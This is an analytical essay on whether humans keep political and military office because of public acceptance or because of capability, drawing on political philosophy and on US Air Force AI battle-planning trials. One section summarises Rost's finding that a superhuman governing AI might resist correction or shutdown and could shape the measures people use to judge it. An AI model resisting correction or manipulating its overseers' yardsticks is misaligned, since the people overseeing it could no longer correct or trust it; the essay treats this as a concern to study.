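# Public Legitimacy and Technical Capability as Grounds for Human Political and Military Authority under AI

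## The claim, its rivals and what would test it

Every state gives certain people the legal power to make decisions that bind everyone else. A minister signs regulations, the official who heads a ministry commits its money, and a general orders troops to attack. Each holds an office, which is a public post that carries this power. The reading, drafting and analysis that go into these decisions are separate from the power to make them, and AI systems now do a growing share of this work. Schneier and Sanders, in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), describe uses of AI in executives, courts and legislatures. They distinguish government "with" AI, which they think has already begun, from government "by" AI, which they do not expect soon.

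One view is that even once machines can do the work, people will stay in elected office, the senior civil service and military command because the public accepts only human rulers. If so, the authority of these people (their recognised power to issue directives that others must follow) depends on public opinion, which can change. Other explanations fit the present facts about as well but imply different futures.

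### An office and its tasks

Economists who study automation split a job into tasks, because machines take over tasks one at a time. The economist Daniel Susskind uses this division in *What Will Remain for People to Do* to ask what paid work would survive if machines did every economically useful task better than people. A public office differs from most jobs because its holder would still have the legal power to decide, and would still have to answer for the result, even if machines did all the paperwork.

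A British secretary of state is the minister in charge of a department. Most of what she reads for a decision comes as a "submission", a paper in which civil servants explain why the decision has come up, set out several options with their risks and benefits, and recommend what to do, according to *Making decisions in government*, a guide for ministers by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. She drafts little, and others in the department write almost all the letters sent in her name, as the Institute notes elsewhere. She doesn't do much of the analysis either. The former cabinet minister Patrick McLoughlin said, "You are not there as an expert in the department." She does more of the negotiating herself, with ministers whose departments a decision affects and with backbench MPs. Then she decides, and she answers to parliament for the whole department, including for errors that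 were not hers. The Institute's *Government ministers* quotes Amber Rudd, a former home secretary, who thought that the department's mistakes required her resignation "irrespective of my own mistakes".

The permanent secretary, the top official of the same department, reads what the department and its agencies report, leads the civil servants who draft the submissions, and is the minister's most senior policy adviser. The analysis that most clearly belongs to this post is of spending. According to the Institute for Government's *Permanent secretaries*, the holder must account to parliament for spending on four tests: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. If the minister wants to spend in a way that fails these tests and discussion does not resolve the problem, the permanent secretary can ask for a formal written instruction to proceed. The permanent secretary therefore decides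 how to run the department, but on policy can do little more than advise and record an objection. A committee of MPs questions the permanent secretary about the spending, while the minister answers for the policy.

A general's staff prepares a battle roughly as civil servants prepare a bill. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, a US Army body, staff officers gather information in their own fields, assess it and turn it into recommendations. The commander reads their work, drafts a statement of intent and planning guidance, weighs the risk to the force against the risk to the mission, and chooses a course of action, a plan for which forces do what, when and where. Generals also negotiate. *The Officer at Work* (Swain and Pierce, 2017) recounts how Matthew Ridgway, whose airborne division was to drop on Rome in 1943, took his objections to the theatre commander and persuaded him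 to send two men ahead to look. They radioed back that conditions were bad, and the drop was cancelled when the planes were already on the runway.

Generals have very wide responsibility. Under *ADP 6-0* (2019), a US Army manual on command, commanders may delegate authority by handing over a decision while keeping the power to take it back, but they remain responsible for their subordinates' failures. No planning software could meet the manual's requirement that "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters".

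In all three posts, other people already do much of the reading, drafting and analysis. A minister who writes none of the letters and knows less than the staff is still the minister. This gives the claim some initial plausibility, because it shows that a person can keep an office while others do many of its tasks. But it shows this only when the tasks pass to other people, whom the minister can question and parliament can summon.

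### The claim in two parts

The claim is that machines can do the tasks of political and military office, or soon will be able to, and that humans will keep these posts because the public accepts only humans in them. The first part concerns technical capability, meaning how well a person or machine performs the tasks of an office by a stated measure. Most of the dispute is about the second part, whether public acceptance is the reason humans will stay in office. The fact that ministers and generals are still people does not settle this, since every rival explanation fits it too.

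Cheng (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation*, comes close to stating the whole claim. Cheng uses "transformative AI" (TAI) to mean systems that outperform people at all cognitive and physical work. Even with such systems, Cheng expects people to refuse to hand over the final decision in some roles, including legislator, government official and military commander. In some cases they would refuse simply because they don't trust the machine, however well it performs. Cheng expects this resistance to weaken slowly as systems prove reliable, but also expects society to reserve many of these roles for humans permanently.

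This is an informal thought exercise without data, and it mixes different kinds of reasons. Worry about how a system behaves in unusual situations concerns performance, so a better system would remove it. The belief that humans will best look after the interests of other humans is harder to classify. It may be a prediction about how a machine would behave, which evidence could overturn. If it is instead a conviction about who is entitled to represent whom, test results would not change it.

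### Four rival explanations

The simplest rival claim is that machines still cannot do the work. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) mocks technologists who keep predicting that war at machine speed is ten years away. Only current trials can settle whether that judgement still holds. Defenders of human command often appeal to intuition, the experienced officer's fast and inexplicable sense of what to do. An article in War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, questions that defence and suggests that decision-making may pass to machines even in war. If intuition is only quick problem-solving that the expert cannot describe, it is a capability that a machine could match.

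Another rival explanation is that the law allows only people to hold this authority. American military law, as Swain and Pierce report, defines a commanding officer as a commissioned officer, and Army regulations bar civilians below the national leadership from command. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that under German constitutional law only officials whose appointment traces back through the government to parliament may exercise sovereign powers. Private bodies are sometimes an exception, but this requires explicit justification, which can include superior expertise. But legislatures can amend most laws. If they leave these alone because voters would object, the legal explanation reduces to the claim about acceptance.

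Or perhaps incumbents control their own replacement. A British prime minister chooses the ministers and can dismiss them for any reason. According to the Institute for Government, prime ministers appoint people to reward them, build alliances or signal a change of policy, and only "sometimes" based on an assessment of their performance. Appointing a machine would not reward a supporter or win over a faction. Market pressure is also weak, as Cheng observes of many such roles, because no competitor can undercut a cabinet that declines to automate itself. Armies face more competitive pressure because an enemy with faster command can beat them.

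The remaining rival explanation is that someone must be punishable. Swain and Pierce treat authority, responsibility and accountability as inseparable, and they take the expectation of a sanction as the usual sign that a person is responsible. A machine has no career or liberty to lose. But this explanation requires only that some human take the blame. An official could meet that requirement by keeping formal authority (the legal right to decide) even if effective authority (actual influence over the decision) had passed to someone or something else.

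Susskind adds that people may keep some work because of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it can be efficient to leave people the tasks where the machines' lead is smallest. This explains little about why people would keep political or military authority, because so few people hold senior posts. Britain has around forty permanent secretaries, and freeing some computers for other work would not be reason enough to leave them in charge of departments.

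### The counterfactual test

If a machine matched an officeholder at every task, would a human still hold the post? Would a human still hold it if the public then came to accept machines in office as readily as humans?

| Why humans hold office | A machine matches the holder, opinion unchanged | The public then comes to accept machines |
|---|---|---|
| The public accepts only humans | The human stays | The human goes |
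| Machines cannot do the work | The human goes | No further effect |
| The law requires a person | The human stays | The human stays until the law changes |
| Incumbents control replacement | The human stays | The human stays unless voters can force the issue |
| Someone must be punishable | The human stays | The human stays unless another person can take the blame |

"Every task" needs a restriction. If being a person whom voters chose counts as a task, no machine can ever match it, and the wording alone settles the test. The test should include only tasks that a judge could mark without knowing who did them, for example by the quality of a draft, the accuracy of a forecast or the terms won in a negotiation. Holding the legal power and answering for its use are part of the office and should not count as tasks.

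A harder problem is that public opinion depends partly on how well AI performs. Susskind doubts that preferences for a human process are "lexicographic", meaning so absolute that no improvement in results could outweigh them. On this view, few people would still insist on a human judge if the machine became good enough. If that is also true of ministers, public acceptance is hardly a separate ground of authority. People would demand better performance from AI than from a human, and would accept AI some time after it met that standard.

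Susskind distinguishes these preferences from moral limits, where people believe that a human ought to do the task. Schneier, in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, draws such a limit between questions of fact, which should go to the more accurate tool, and questions about the right thing to do, which should stay with people. Susskind argues that positions of this kind hold only if they do not depend on results. If a defender adds that human judgment also produces decisions that are better or easier to explain, that part of the argument fails once machines are good enough.

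The order in which machines take over posts would also be evidence. British law requires permanent secretaries to be appointed on merit after fair and open competition, but sets no such requirement for ministers. If machines matched humans at both jobs but were allowed to hold only the civil service post, capability alone would not explain the difference. It would take more evidence to tell whether the cause was public attachment to elected humans or the self-interest of the people making the appointments.

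### Two meanings of legitimacy, and three routes to acceptance

Writers on this subject use "legitimate" in two senses. Normative legitimacy is the moral right to rule, whatever people think. A popular mayor who secretly stuffed the ballot boxes lacks it, even if the whole town believes the result. Public acceptance, also called sociological legitimacy, is people's belief that a authority has the right to rule, as when a driver pays a parking fine because she believes the council is entitled to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) warns that scholars outside political philosophy often call a government legitimate when they mean only that its citizens accept it. The claim about human office-holders concerns acceptance. Whether superior competence could give a machine the *right* to rule is a question for philosophers such as Joseph Raz and David Estlund,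 and the public might get the answer wrong.

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three sources of acceptance. People may obey out of tradition, as subjects obey a hereditary king; out of charisma, as followers obey a leader they think extraordinary; or on legal-rational grounds, because they believe in the rules and in the right of officeholders under those rules to give orders. Engel describes the rational source as success in solving social problems, but Weber meant belief in legality. If people accept whoever takes office under the rules, a change in the law could lead them to accept a machine, whereas the claim assumes that acceptance must come first.

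The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which rests on who chose the decision-makers, from output legitimacy, which rests on how good the results are. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which rests on how decisions are made. A tenant puts up with the residents' committee because she could vote for its members (input). A parent accepts the loss of a school place because the school followed its published criteria and heard the appeal (throughput). Commuters are content with the transport authority while the trains run, even if they can't name its head (output). Rule by algorithm would rely on output legitimacy. The Jakarta Post (2026) likens it to technocracy, where legitimacy comes from outcomes rather than process.

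These routes are difficult to tell apart from outside, as an experiment by Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale shows. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default the recipient was chosen at random, but participants could pay for a say in the choice. The more influence they could have, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would pick recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted the vote as a means to the result, although their payments could also suggest that they valued having a say for its own sake. The participants were mostly students, the stakes were small and no machine was involved. Still, the finding suggests that some support for elected humans may rest on what people expect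 them to do rather than on a preference for human rule as such.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish whether a machine could have a right to rule, but not predict who will hold office. Trials comparing machines with people test the capability explanation directly, but their results are convincing only for the tasks they include. Even if a machine won every trial, that would not show that anyone would put it in office.

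Measurements of AI use in ministries, parliaments and military staffs track which tasks have moved to AI. They probably miss some use because, as Schneier and Sanders point out, a judge who consults an AI may have no duty to disclose it. A count of users also does not show whether an official weighed the AI's draft or merely signed it.

The claim is mainly about public opinion, which polls measure mostly by asking about a situation respondents have never faced. Real votes have consequences, but when an AI is on the ballot, parties, personalities and publicity can also influence the result. Survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different descriptions and compare their answers, come closest to the counterfactual test because they can hold the quality of a decision fixed and change only who made it. However, the decision is usually imaginary, and the answers record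 opinion at a single moment, though it may be changing.

Economic models of delegated power work out what happens when an official relies on a better-informed agent, given assumptions about what each wants and knows. They can show that an official could stay in office while losing control of decisions, but observation is needed to establish whether this has happened. Legal texts are the strongest of these sources on who may hold office today, but they are weak evidence of how long the rule would last if voters stopped caring about it.

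## Philosophical arguments on whether competence gives a right to rule

Even if trials showed that a machine set public budgets better than any minister, that alone would not settle whether anyone had a duty to obey it. Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they were wise, and political philosophers still disagree about whether wisdom is the right kind of qualification. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz was writing about human governments, but his is the modern theory that extends most easily to machines.

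### Raz's service conception

Raz held that a legitimate authority serves people by helping them do what they already have good reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three theses in this "service conception". The dependence thesis is that directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the people directed. Under the normal justification thesis, the test for authority is whether people are likely to comply better with those reasons by accepting the directives as binding than by trying to follow the reasons directly. The pre-emption thesis is that a directive replaces people's own reasons for or against the act, rather than being weighed alongside them as advice would be.

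Ten towns on one river might each have a council that pays for its own flood defences. Every council has reason to protect its residents, avoid flooding its neighbours and not waste money, but each builds walls that push water down to the next town. A machine could instead set a single budget of £100 million for the whole river, with £60 million for upstream storage basins that no council would have paid for alone. If the machine bases its decisions on the councils' own reasons, and not on which towns have marginal seats, it satisfies the dependence thesis. It also satisfies the normal justification thesis if yearly flood losses would average £50 million when the councils plan for themselves and £30 million when they follow the machine at the same cost. Pre-emption means that each council then pays its share without reopening the question, even if its engineer prefers a higher wall, because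 the machine has already taken the engineer's reasons into account.

Critics call it irrational to follow an authority while ignoring the facts of a particular case. Raz answered that people can watch for clear mistakes and override only those. For example, a council could refuse to pay for repairs to a pumping station that no longer exists.

The three theses do not mention human beings, so a machine might satisfy them, but lucky results would not give it legitimate authority. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, imagines a flight attendant who panics during an evacuation and shouts random instructions that happen to work. Peter denies that the attendant has legitimate authority, because such authority requires the ability to identify what the passengers have reason to do, or at least a readiness to defer to someone who can. A machine would need a track record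 long enough for people to tell its skill from luck, which is hard to get for floods that come once a century.

Raz's theory also grants authority separately for each person and subject. A council would have no duty to follow a machine that its own hydrologists outperformed, and a machine's success with flood budgets would give it no authority over schools. For this reason Raz doubted that states have all the authority they claim. He also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than getting the best result. Even if government psychologists could choose a man's friends better than he could, he would have no duty to accept their choices.

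Public acceptance matters in this theory because it affects coordination, which Raz considered a major source of political authority. The river budget works only if most councils pay. If they would ignore a machine but follow a minister with a slightly worse plan, they may do better under the minister, who then has the stronger claim to authority. Acceptance supports the minister's claim only by improving results, so the minister would lose this advantage if the councils became willing to follow the machine.

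### The expert and the boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this expertise gives them authority. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even in medicine, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's knowledge. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other source, and Estlund argues that knowledge alone cannot supply it.

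Estlund proposes instead that a justification for rule must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Qualified views exclude those of the crazy and the vicious, such as people who think their own race should rule the others, but include many that are mistaken. Estlund argues that even if the pope had a direct line to God's will, that would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

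Accuracy still matters. If only fairness mattered, a country could choose its laws by tossing a coin, since that gives no one more influence than anyone else. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. On Estlund's account, democracy likewise has to do better than chance, and it has to be the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view. A more accurate procedure, such as a machine that always chose well, would in his view still lack authority if it were not acceptable to all of them.

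*The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) replies that "because I know best" sounds like a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us", and that the acceptability requirement comes close to assuming what it should prove. This worry about circularity has some force when the candidate is a machine. No machine could have authority, however good it was, if the view that only humans may rule is a qualified one, but that view cannot block the machine if it is closer to racial prejudice. Estlund deliberately leaves the list of disqualifications open, so his theory does not settle which it is. A poll could not settle it either, because acceptability to qualified points of view is a moral standard, and a majority might reject a machine on disqualified grounds or welcome one that a reasonable minority could refuse.

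*Authority and Expertise* argues against rule by experts without relying on that requirement. It argues that an expert's authority is meant to make up for other people's unreliability, so it is justified only if a policy of obeying the expert does not run into very similar problems. For example, a council that can't judge a flood plan may be no better at judging which machine to trust, or at noticing when a reliable one has started to fail. This objection is weaker if the machine's reliability is obvious to everyone.

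### Advice, orders and the limits of expertise

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, argues against the normal justification thesis. He claims that even when an authority passes its test, people do not normally have good reason to let the authority's directives replace their own judgment. A patient can often benefit from a doctor's knowledge by giving the doctor's advice great weight, while keeping the right to decide. Himma points to people with cancer or AIDS who check what their doctors tell them against recent research. If giving advice great weight is enough, it is better to keep one's own judgment, and the supposed authority is really an adviser. Each council on the river would then treat the machine's budget as very probably right but still make up its own mind.

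But Himma allows exceptions, and a very good machine might fall under one of them. Someone who knew that an authority was sincere and infallible about her interests could reasonably let its directives replace her own judgment, however competent she was. So could someone who knew that she was unable to judge the matter, since second-guessing a better judge would mostly add mistakes. Coordination is also a difficulty for Himma. If ten councils each give the budget great weight but three decide against it, the basins may never get built. His other main point, that having good reason to accept an authority does not establish its right to rule, applies even to a perfect machine.

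Stephen Darwall distinguishes having good reason to follow someone's directions from being accountable to that person for following them. Suppose a client would do better with her money if she treated her financial adviser's suggestions as orders. The normal justification thesis seems to give the adviser authority, yet a client who ignores him has not failed in any duty to him. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall 2007) holds that one person has practical authority over another only if the second is responsible to the first for complying with valid demands. Darwall's example is a man standing on a woman's foot. Her pain gives him a reason to move that any bystander could notice, but her demand gives him a different reason, which exists only because she has the standing to make demands of him.

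Peter reports that Raz agreed that expertise alone is not enough and said that it must be "mixed with other considerations", such as a need for coordination. But Raz did not accept that a duty to obey must be something the authority can claim as its right.

Peter herself defends expertise as one possible ground of authority. She argues that people are answerable for beliefs they should not hold given their evidence, and that they can be answerable in the same way for ignoring truths about what they ought to do. An authority's directive differs from advice because it activates a dormant reason. A driver already has reason to stop if anyone crosses the road, and a pedestrian who steps out activates that reason. A rule about which side to drive on does the same for everyone who had reason to coordinate. By this test the river budget could bind the councils, because they already had reason to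 join a common plan and the machine has now supplied one. The financial adviser's instruction activates no such reason.

Peter expects this kind of authority to be limited, because in politics expertise often "tends to run out rather quickly". She mentions abortion, climate change and social services, where both the facts and the values are hard to establish. Flood defence is partly like this. A hydrologist can estimate the damage to a village under each plan, but cannot determine from hydrology whether to give up the village to save a larger town, or how much to spend on a medieval bridge. Peter says that where people can validly contest the experts' claims, authority has to come from accountability to one another. This can be achieved, for instance, through a procedure that everyone has agreed to follow, as when two people in a dispute appoint an arbitrator.

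On Peter's view, human officials also undermine their legitimacy when they disregard robust expertise, so a minister who rejected a well-tested flood model could lose authority. But to say that a machine "always chooses well" assumes a standard for choosing well. Even if there is a right answer about the village and the machine has it, the machine does not have an expert's authority as long as reasonable people can dispute that answer.

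### Arguments that do not depend on error

*Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises two other arguments that would apply even if everyone agreed that the machine chose well. One, from Thomas Christiano, grounds democratic authority in public equality, the requirement that institutions treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. Even if the machine's budget gives every resident's interests equal weight, a woman whose street floods has to take this on trust unless she can see how the machine compared her street with others. Equal votes are easier to recognise as equal treatment, although they do not guarantee an equal result.

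Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which requires that nobody have an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in another person's life, even if they never use it. A landlord who can evict a tenant at will dominates her even if he is kind and never does it. By the same reasoning, an AI that governs people dominates them if they cannot contest its decisions and stop it, however well it chooses.

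Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, denies that competence alone gives anyone a right to exercise power. Those in power must also follow proper procedures, stay within limits, and have been authorised by the people they have power over. Lazar thinks officials owe citizens explanations because citizens must be able to tell whether these conditions are met. He imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to pick 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of whom it picked. None of the constables can prove their appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any authority.

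Officials owe these explanations mainly to the political community, because they act in its name and with its resources. They need only make it possible for a reasonably competent citizen to find out whether the system is working as it should, rather than explain every decision to everyone. Lazar illustrates why good results are not enough with a person who makes every decision by horoscope and, by chance, does very well. Someone who made the same choices and understood them would be more self-determining, and he thinks the same is true of communities.

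An obvious objection is that patients would choose a poorly understood treatment over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar answers that medicine has trials to measure accuracy, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that doctors and patients share, all of which politics often lacks. This answer is weaker if we assume that the machine is accurate. Lazar then has to rely on his other claim, that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. He accepts that very high stakes can override this reason and that legitimacy comes in degrees.

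### Automated politicians and lawmakers

Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, asks whether the usual arguments for democracy would hold up against an "algocrat", an AI that rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good. He also considers less radical ideas, such as chatbots that run for office and personal bots that negotiate laws for their owners. He doubts that a chatbot could strike compromises, manage staff and sit on committees without human supervision. Trials could prove him wrong about that, and the doubt doesn't apply to the algocrat, which is assumed to have whatever capabilities the job requires.

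Lechterman argues that philosophers who value democracy only for its results would have to accept a reliable and secure algocrat, and even regard handing power to it as a moral obligation. Other philosophers value democracy because unequal power marks some people as inferior. Lechterman points out that an algocrat might not create a social hierarchy, because it would not live among people as a privileged member of society. This argument overlooks the people who build and maintain the algocrat. Lazar notes that the head of the company that makes COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts, could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Citizens would be equal under an algocrat only if nobody had that kind of influence over it.

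Lechterman thinks an interest in not being alienated may remain. If laws do not come from citizens' own agency, citizens cannot see their society as something they made, even if it suits them well. He admits that it is unclear how much this interest matters and that many people might give it up for a large reduction in injustice. Some people may want a say mainly for what it gets them, as Engel concluded from his tax experiment.

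Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, starts from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected parliaments with single-issue legislatures. Each would have about 300 citizens chosen by lot, who would serve for three years, hear experts and make law on one subject, such as agriculture. Guerrero expects these bodies to respond better to public opinion and to govern better, because wealthy interests would gain little by buying members with so little power. Slater argues that an advanced AI could do better still on both measures, and so would be preferable if nothing else mattered. His imaginary system, Landru, follows everyone's views continuously and changes policy without waiting for an election. Politicians begin by adopting its proposals, and eventually a referendum hands it all policy decisions. The argument works only against someone who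 thinks the two measures are all that matters, and Slater acknowledges that Guerrero doesn't claim this.

Slater argues that both systems lack authorisation. An assistant who orders new furniture without asking wrongs the employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture. In the same way, a society that does not authorise its important decisions is no longer the author of its own life. Slater leaves room for machines to draft laws, but he wants regular votes on what they propose, and explanations that at least some people can understand and pass on to the rest.

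He does not say how often is enough, which matters because he counts electing a representative as a form of authorisation. If one vote every five years authorises everything a minister does in between, it is hard to see why such a vote could not also authorise Landru, provided voters understood Landru's reasons as well as they understand a minister's.

### Rulers whom people cannot follow

Rost doubts that voters could. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled share a way of thinking, so the ruled can follow and judge what their rulers do. Rost tests these theories on an AI for which this is false. The AI is far more capable than any human institution, but its constitutional mandate is limited, it needs periodic reauthorisation, and human bodies can suspend or dissolve it. Rost also assumes that it at least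 tries to do its job. Even so, the AI fails four of six conditions for structural reasons, and failing any one makes a proposal inadequate.

| Condition | Rost's finding | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot assess reasons that no human mind can follow | Structural, needs new theory |
| Non-domination | The gap in ability itself gives the machine uncontrolled power | Structural, needs new theory |
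| Subsidiarity (deciding at the lowest effective level) | Success in one field creates pressure to hand over others | Structural, better design might help |
| Resilience | Reliance on one system creates a single point of failure | Structural, better design might help |
| Accountability | Transparency, answerability and sanctions all weaken together | Depends largely on technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | Nobody has shown how to guarantee it in so capable a system | Depends on technical progress |

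The finding on legitimacy depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. Researchers may learn to read an opaque system, but people could not follow incomprehensible reasoning even with full access to it. Rost expects the AI's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because a machine confined to reasoning that humans can follow would lose its advantage. This inference seems hasty, because people can often check an answer they could not have found, such as a mathematical proof or a river plan they can run through a flood simulation. It is less clear how they would check a judgment about which village to give up. Rost concedes that if the problem turns out to be opacity, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical one.

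Raz's theory offers another way to justify the machine's authority, since people can judge results without following the reasoning behind them. Rost considers this the most promising approach, but argues that the machine's decisions change the conditions people would have to judge it against, as when its basins alter the river. Rost adds that such a capable system could anticipate and shape the measures people use.

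Rost also responds to the objection that applying standards from democratic theory to something that by definition exceeds human understanding fixes the result in advance. Rost replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions: central banks largely pass on accountability, while a sentencing algorithm partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the conditions can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superhuman system could have met them. The results also have little bearing on a machine that only matched a good minister, unless it did so through reasoning that people could not follow.

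### Whether the ruler has to be human

Under most of these arguments, authority requires an agent that people can choose, remove and hold to account. A human who seized power would fail the conditions set by Pettit and Lazar, while a machine might meet them. Lazar says that algorithms could in principle give the explanations he requires. Non-domination depends on whether people can overrule the machine in practice, and Rost points out that a legal right to do so is not enough if nobody can use it.

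Holding a machine to account is harder than choosing or removing it. Voters could replace a model as they replace a minister, but that would not punish it. If punishment is meant to make officials careful, a machine that always chooses well doesn't need it. But if punishment is meant to give people the blame they deserve, the arrangement must include a human, though not necessarily as the minister. Lazar wants explanations to identify the people who contributed to a decision and to trace authority back to the citizens, much as German constitutional law does for officials.

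Darwall's theory comes closest to requiring that authority be held by a human, because it holds that only members of a community of mutually accountable persons can make valid demands. Strictly, the theory requires only a person, and whether a machine could be a person is a separate dispute. But people can also owe it to each other to follow a machine. Drivers at a red light, for example, are accountable to other drivers and the police for stopping, not to the light itself. As Peter explains, Darwall accepts hierarchies that rest on mutual accountability, including an elected government's power over its citizens. An electorate might adopt the river machine on the same basis. The authority would then belong to the electorate, even though the machine set the budget.

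The interest in non-alienation also concerns citizens' agency, not whether the officeholder is human. People who voted against a human minister may feel as little connection to her laws as to a machine's. A public that insisted on a human in every office would therefore be asking for more than most of these theories require.

### Generals

Voters do not choose generals, but an elected government appoints them and can dismiss them. Central bankers and permanent secretaries are in a similar position. In Rost's account, legislators question central bankers, judge them by published inflation targets and can replace the banks' leaders. The lack of an election would not in itself prevent a government from putting a machine in command, if the government could supervise the machine and remove it from command.

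Raz's argument is stronger for armies than for cabinets. Soldiers have urgent reasons to coordinate, and orders are a clear example of directives that replace the receiver's own reasons. If soldiers gave orders great weight but still decided for themselves, as Himma recommends for medical advice, orders would be much less useful. A machine that completed missions with fewer deaths would therefore have a serious claim on the soldiers' obedience.

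Success in an unjust cause would not be enough to give a commander authority. Christiano imagines George, an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he will run it worse than any other candidate. George best serves his own reasons by following the Nazis' directions, so the normal justification thesis implies that they have authority over him, which seems perverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that authority can exist only within a minimally just system of cooperation. If so, an AI commander fighting for an unjust regime would have no authority, however competent it was.

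The arguments from equality and authorisation apply less directly to military command. Armies are unequal by design, and privates do not have an equal say in decisions about an attack. But citizens need an equal say, through their government, in whether to have an army and what it may do.

The non-domination argument applies more strongly to military command, because a commander controls weapons. Rome could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but for no more than six months. Rost describes how Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. According to Rost, the arrangement worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage over others and faced social and political consequences if he stayed on. A machine in command of an army might have a much greater advantage and might not be restrained by concern for its reputation.

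Lazar applies his duty of explanation directly to the military. Armed forces need not explain AI-assisted decisions to the enemy, but they must explain them to the representatives of the civilians they protect, in a secure setting if necessary. A general who approved a machine's plan but could not explain how the machine had reached it would fail this duty, even if the plan worked.

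## Tests comparing machines with people at the work of government and command

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas that compared software with military staff at planning operations. Other researchers have compared machines with people at forecasting and persuasion, skills that politicians and civil servants need as much as officers do. These tests bear on the first part of the claim, that machines can do the work of political and military office or soon will.

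### Battle plans in seconds

The Air Force calls each trial a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Over about two weeks, software developers build tools for one step of battle planning, and the Air Force compares the results with those of crews working unaided. The first took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*, a notice from a US defence information centre. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the Air Force afterwards said the software had made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

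In DASH-2, later that year, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to find the best available weapon system for destroying an identified target. Henley reports the official results in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. The tools produced solutions in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews without them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

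Henley says the software was as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team responsible for the programme, told reporters that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Crews had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, but the software made subtle errors, such as not accounting for which sensor suits particular weather. The two accounts could both be true if the crews' plans also failed fairly often, but Henley gives no error rate for the crews. The only percentages are for one case, where 70% of the software's recommendations were valid and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

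Errors at that rate matter more when a tool produces so much output. If it produced 6,000 solutions and 70% were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. An officer who spent only ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check one hour of the tool's output. Since no commander needs 6,000 options, someone, or some other program, has to choose the few that the commander sees.

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel faced problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's January 2026 account, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that only 48% of these were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of the best tool's.

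### Why the gap in DASH-3 was so wide

The people in DASH-3 were not doing their usual jobs. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved other kinds of warfare, and the crews had an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the trial was unclassified, the crews also worked with approximations of the networks and data they normally use.

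Both sides received the same briefing, about 20 pages that included the commander's intent and tables of data on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The organisers wanted the crews to be stressed, which is reasonable, since a war would also be stressful and full of unfamiliar problems. But the 48% comes from people working at their limits, some of them quite junior. An experienced staff doing familiar work might score much higher.

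The best tool also had human help. The company that built it had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing into a form its software could use. The planning time probably doesn't include this work. In a real operation, where new reports keep arriving in different formats, someone would have to keep doing it or the developers would have to automate it.

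The Air Force published the score of the best of several tools but only a general figure for people. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 80% of the time, and graders marked 30 plans from each, the highest score would typically be about 90% by luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 97% for the tool against 48% for people unless the graders marked very few plans. The comparison is still uneven, because the best crew may have done far better than 48%. It is a good argument for buying the tool, since the Air Force would buy only the best one and can't staff every headquarters with its best crew, but it doesn't show that software in general plans better than people.

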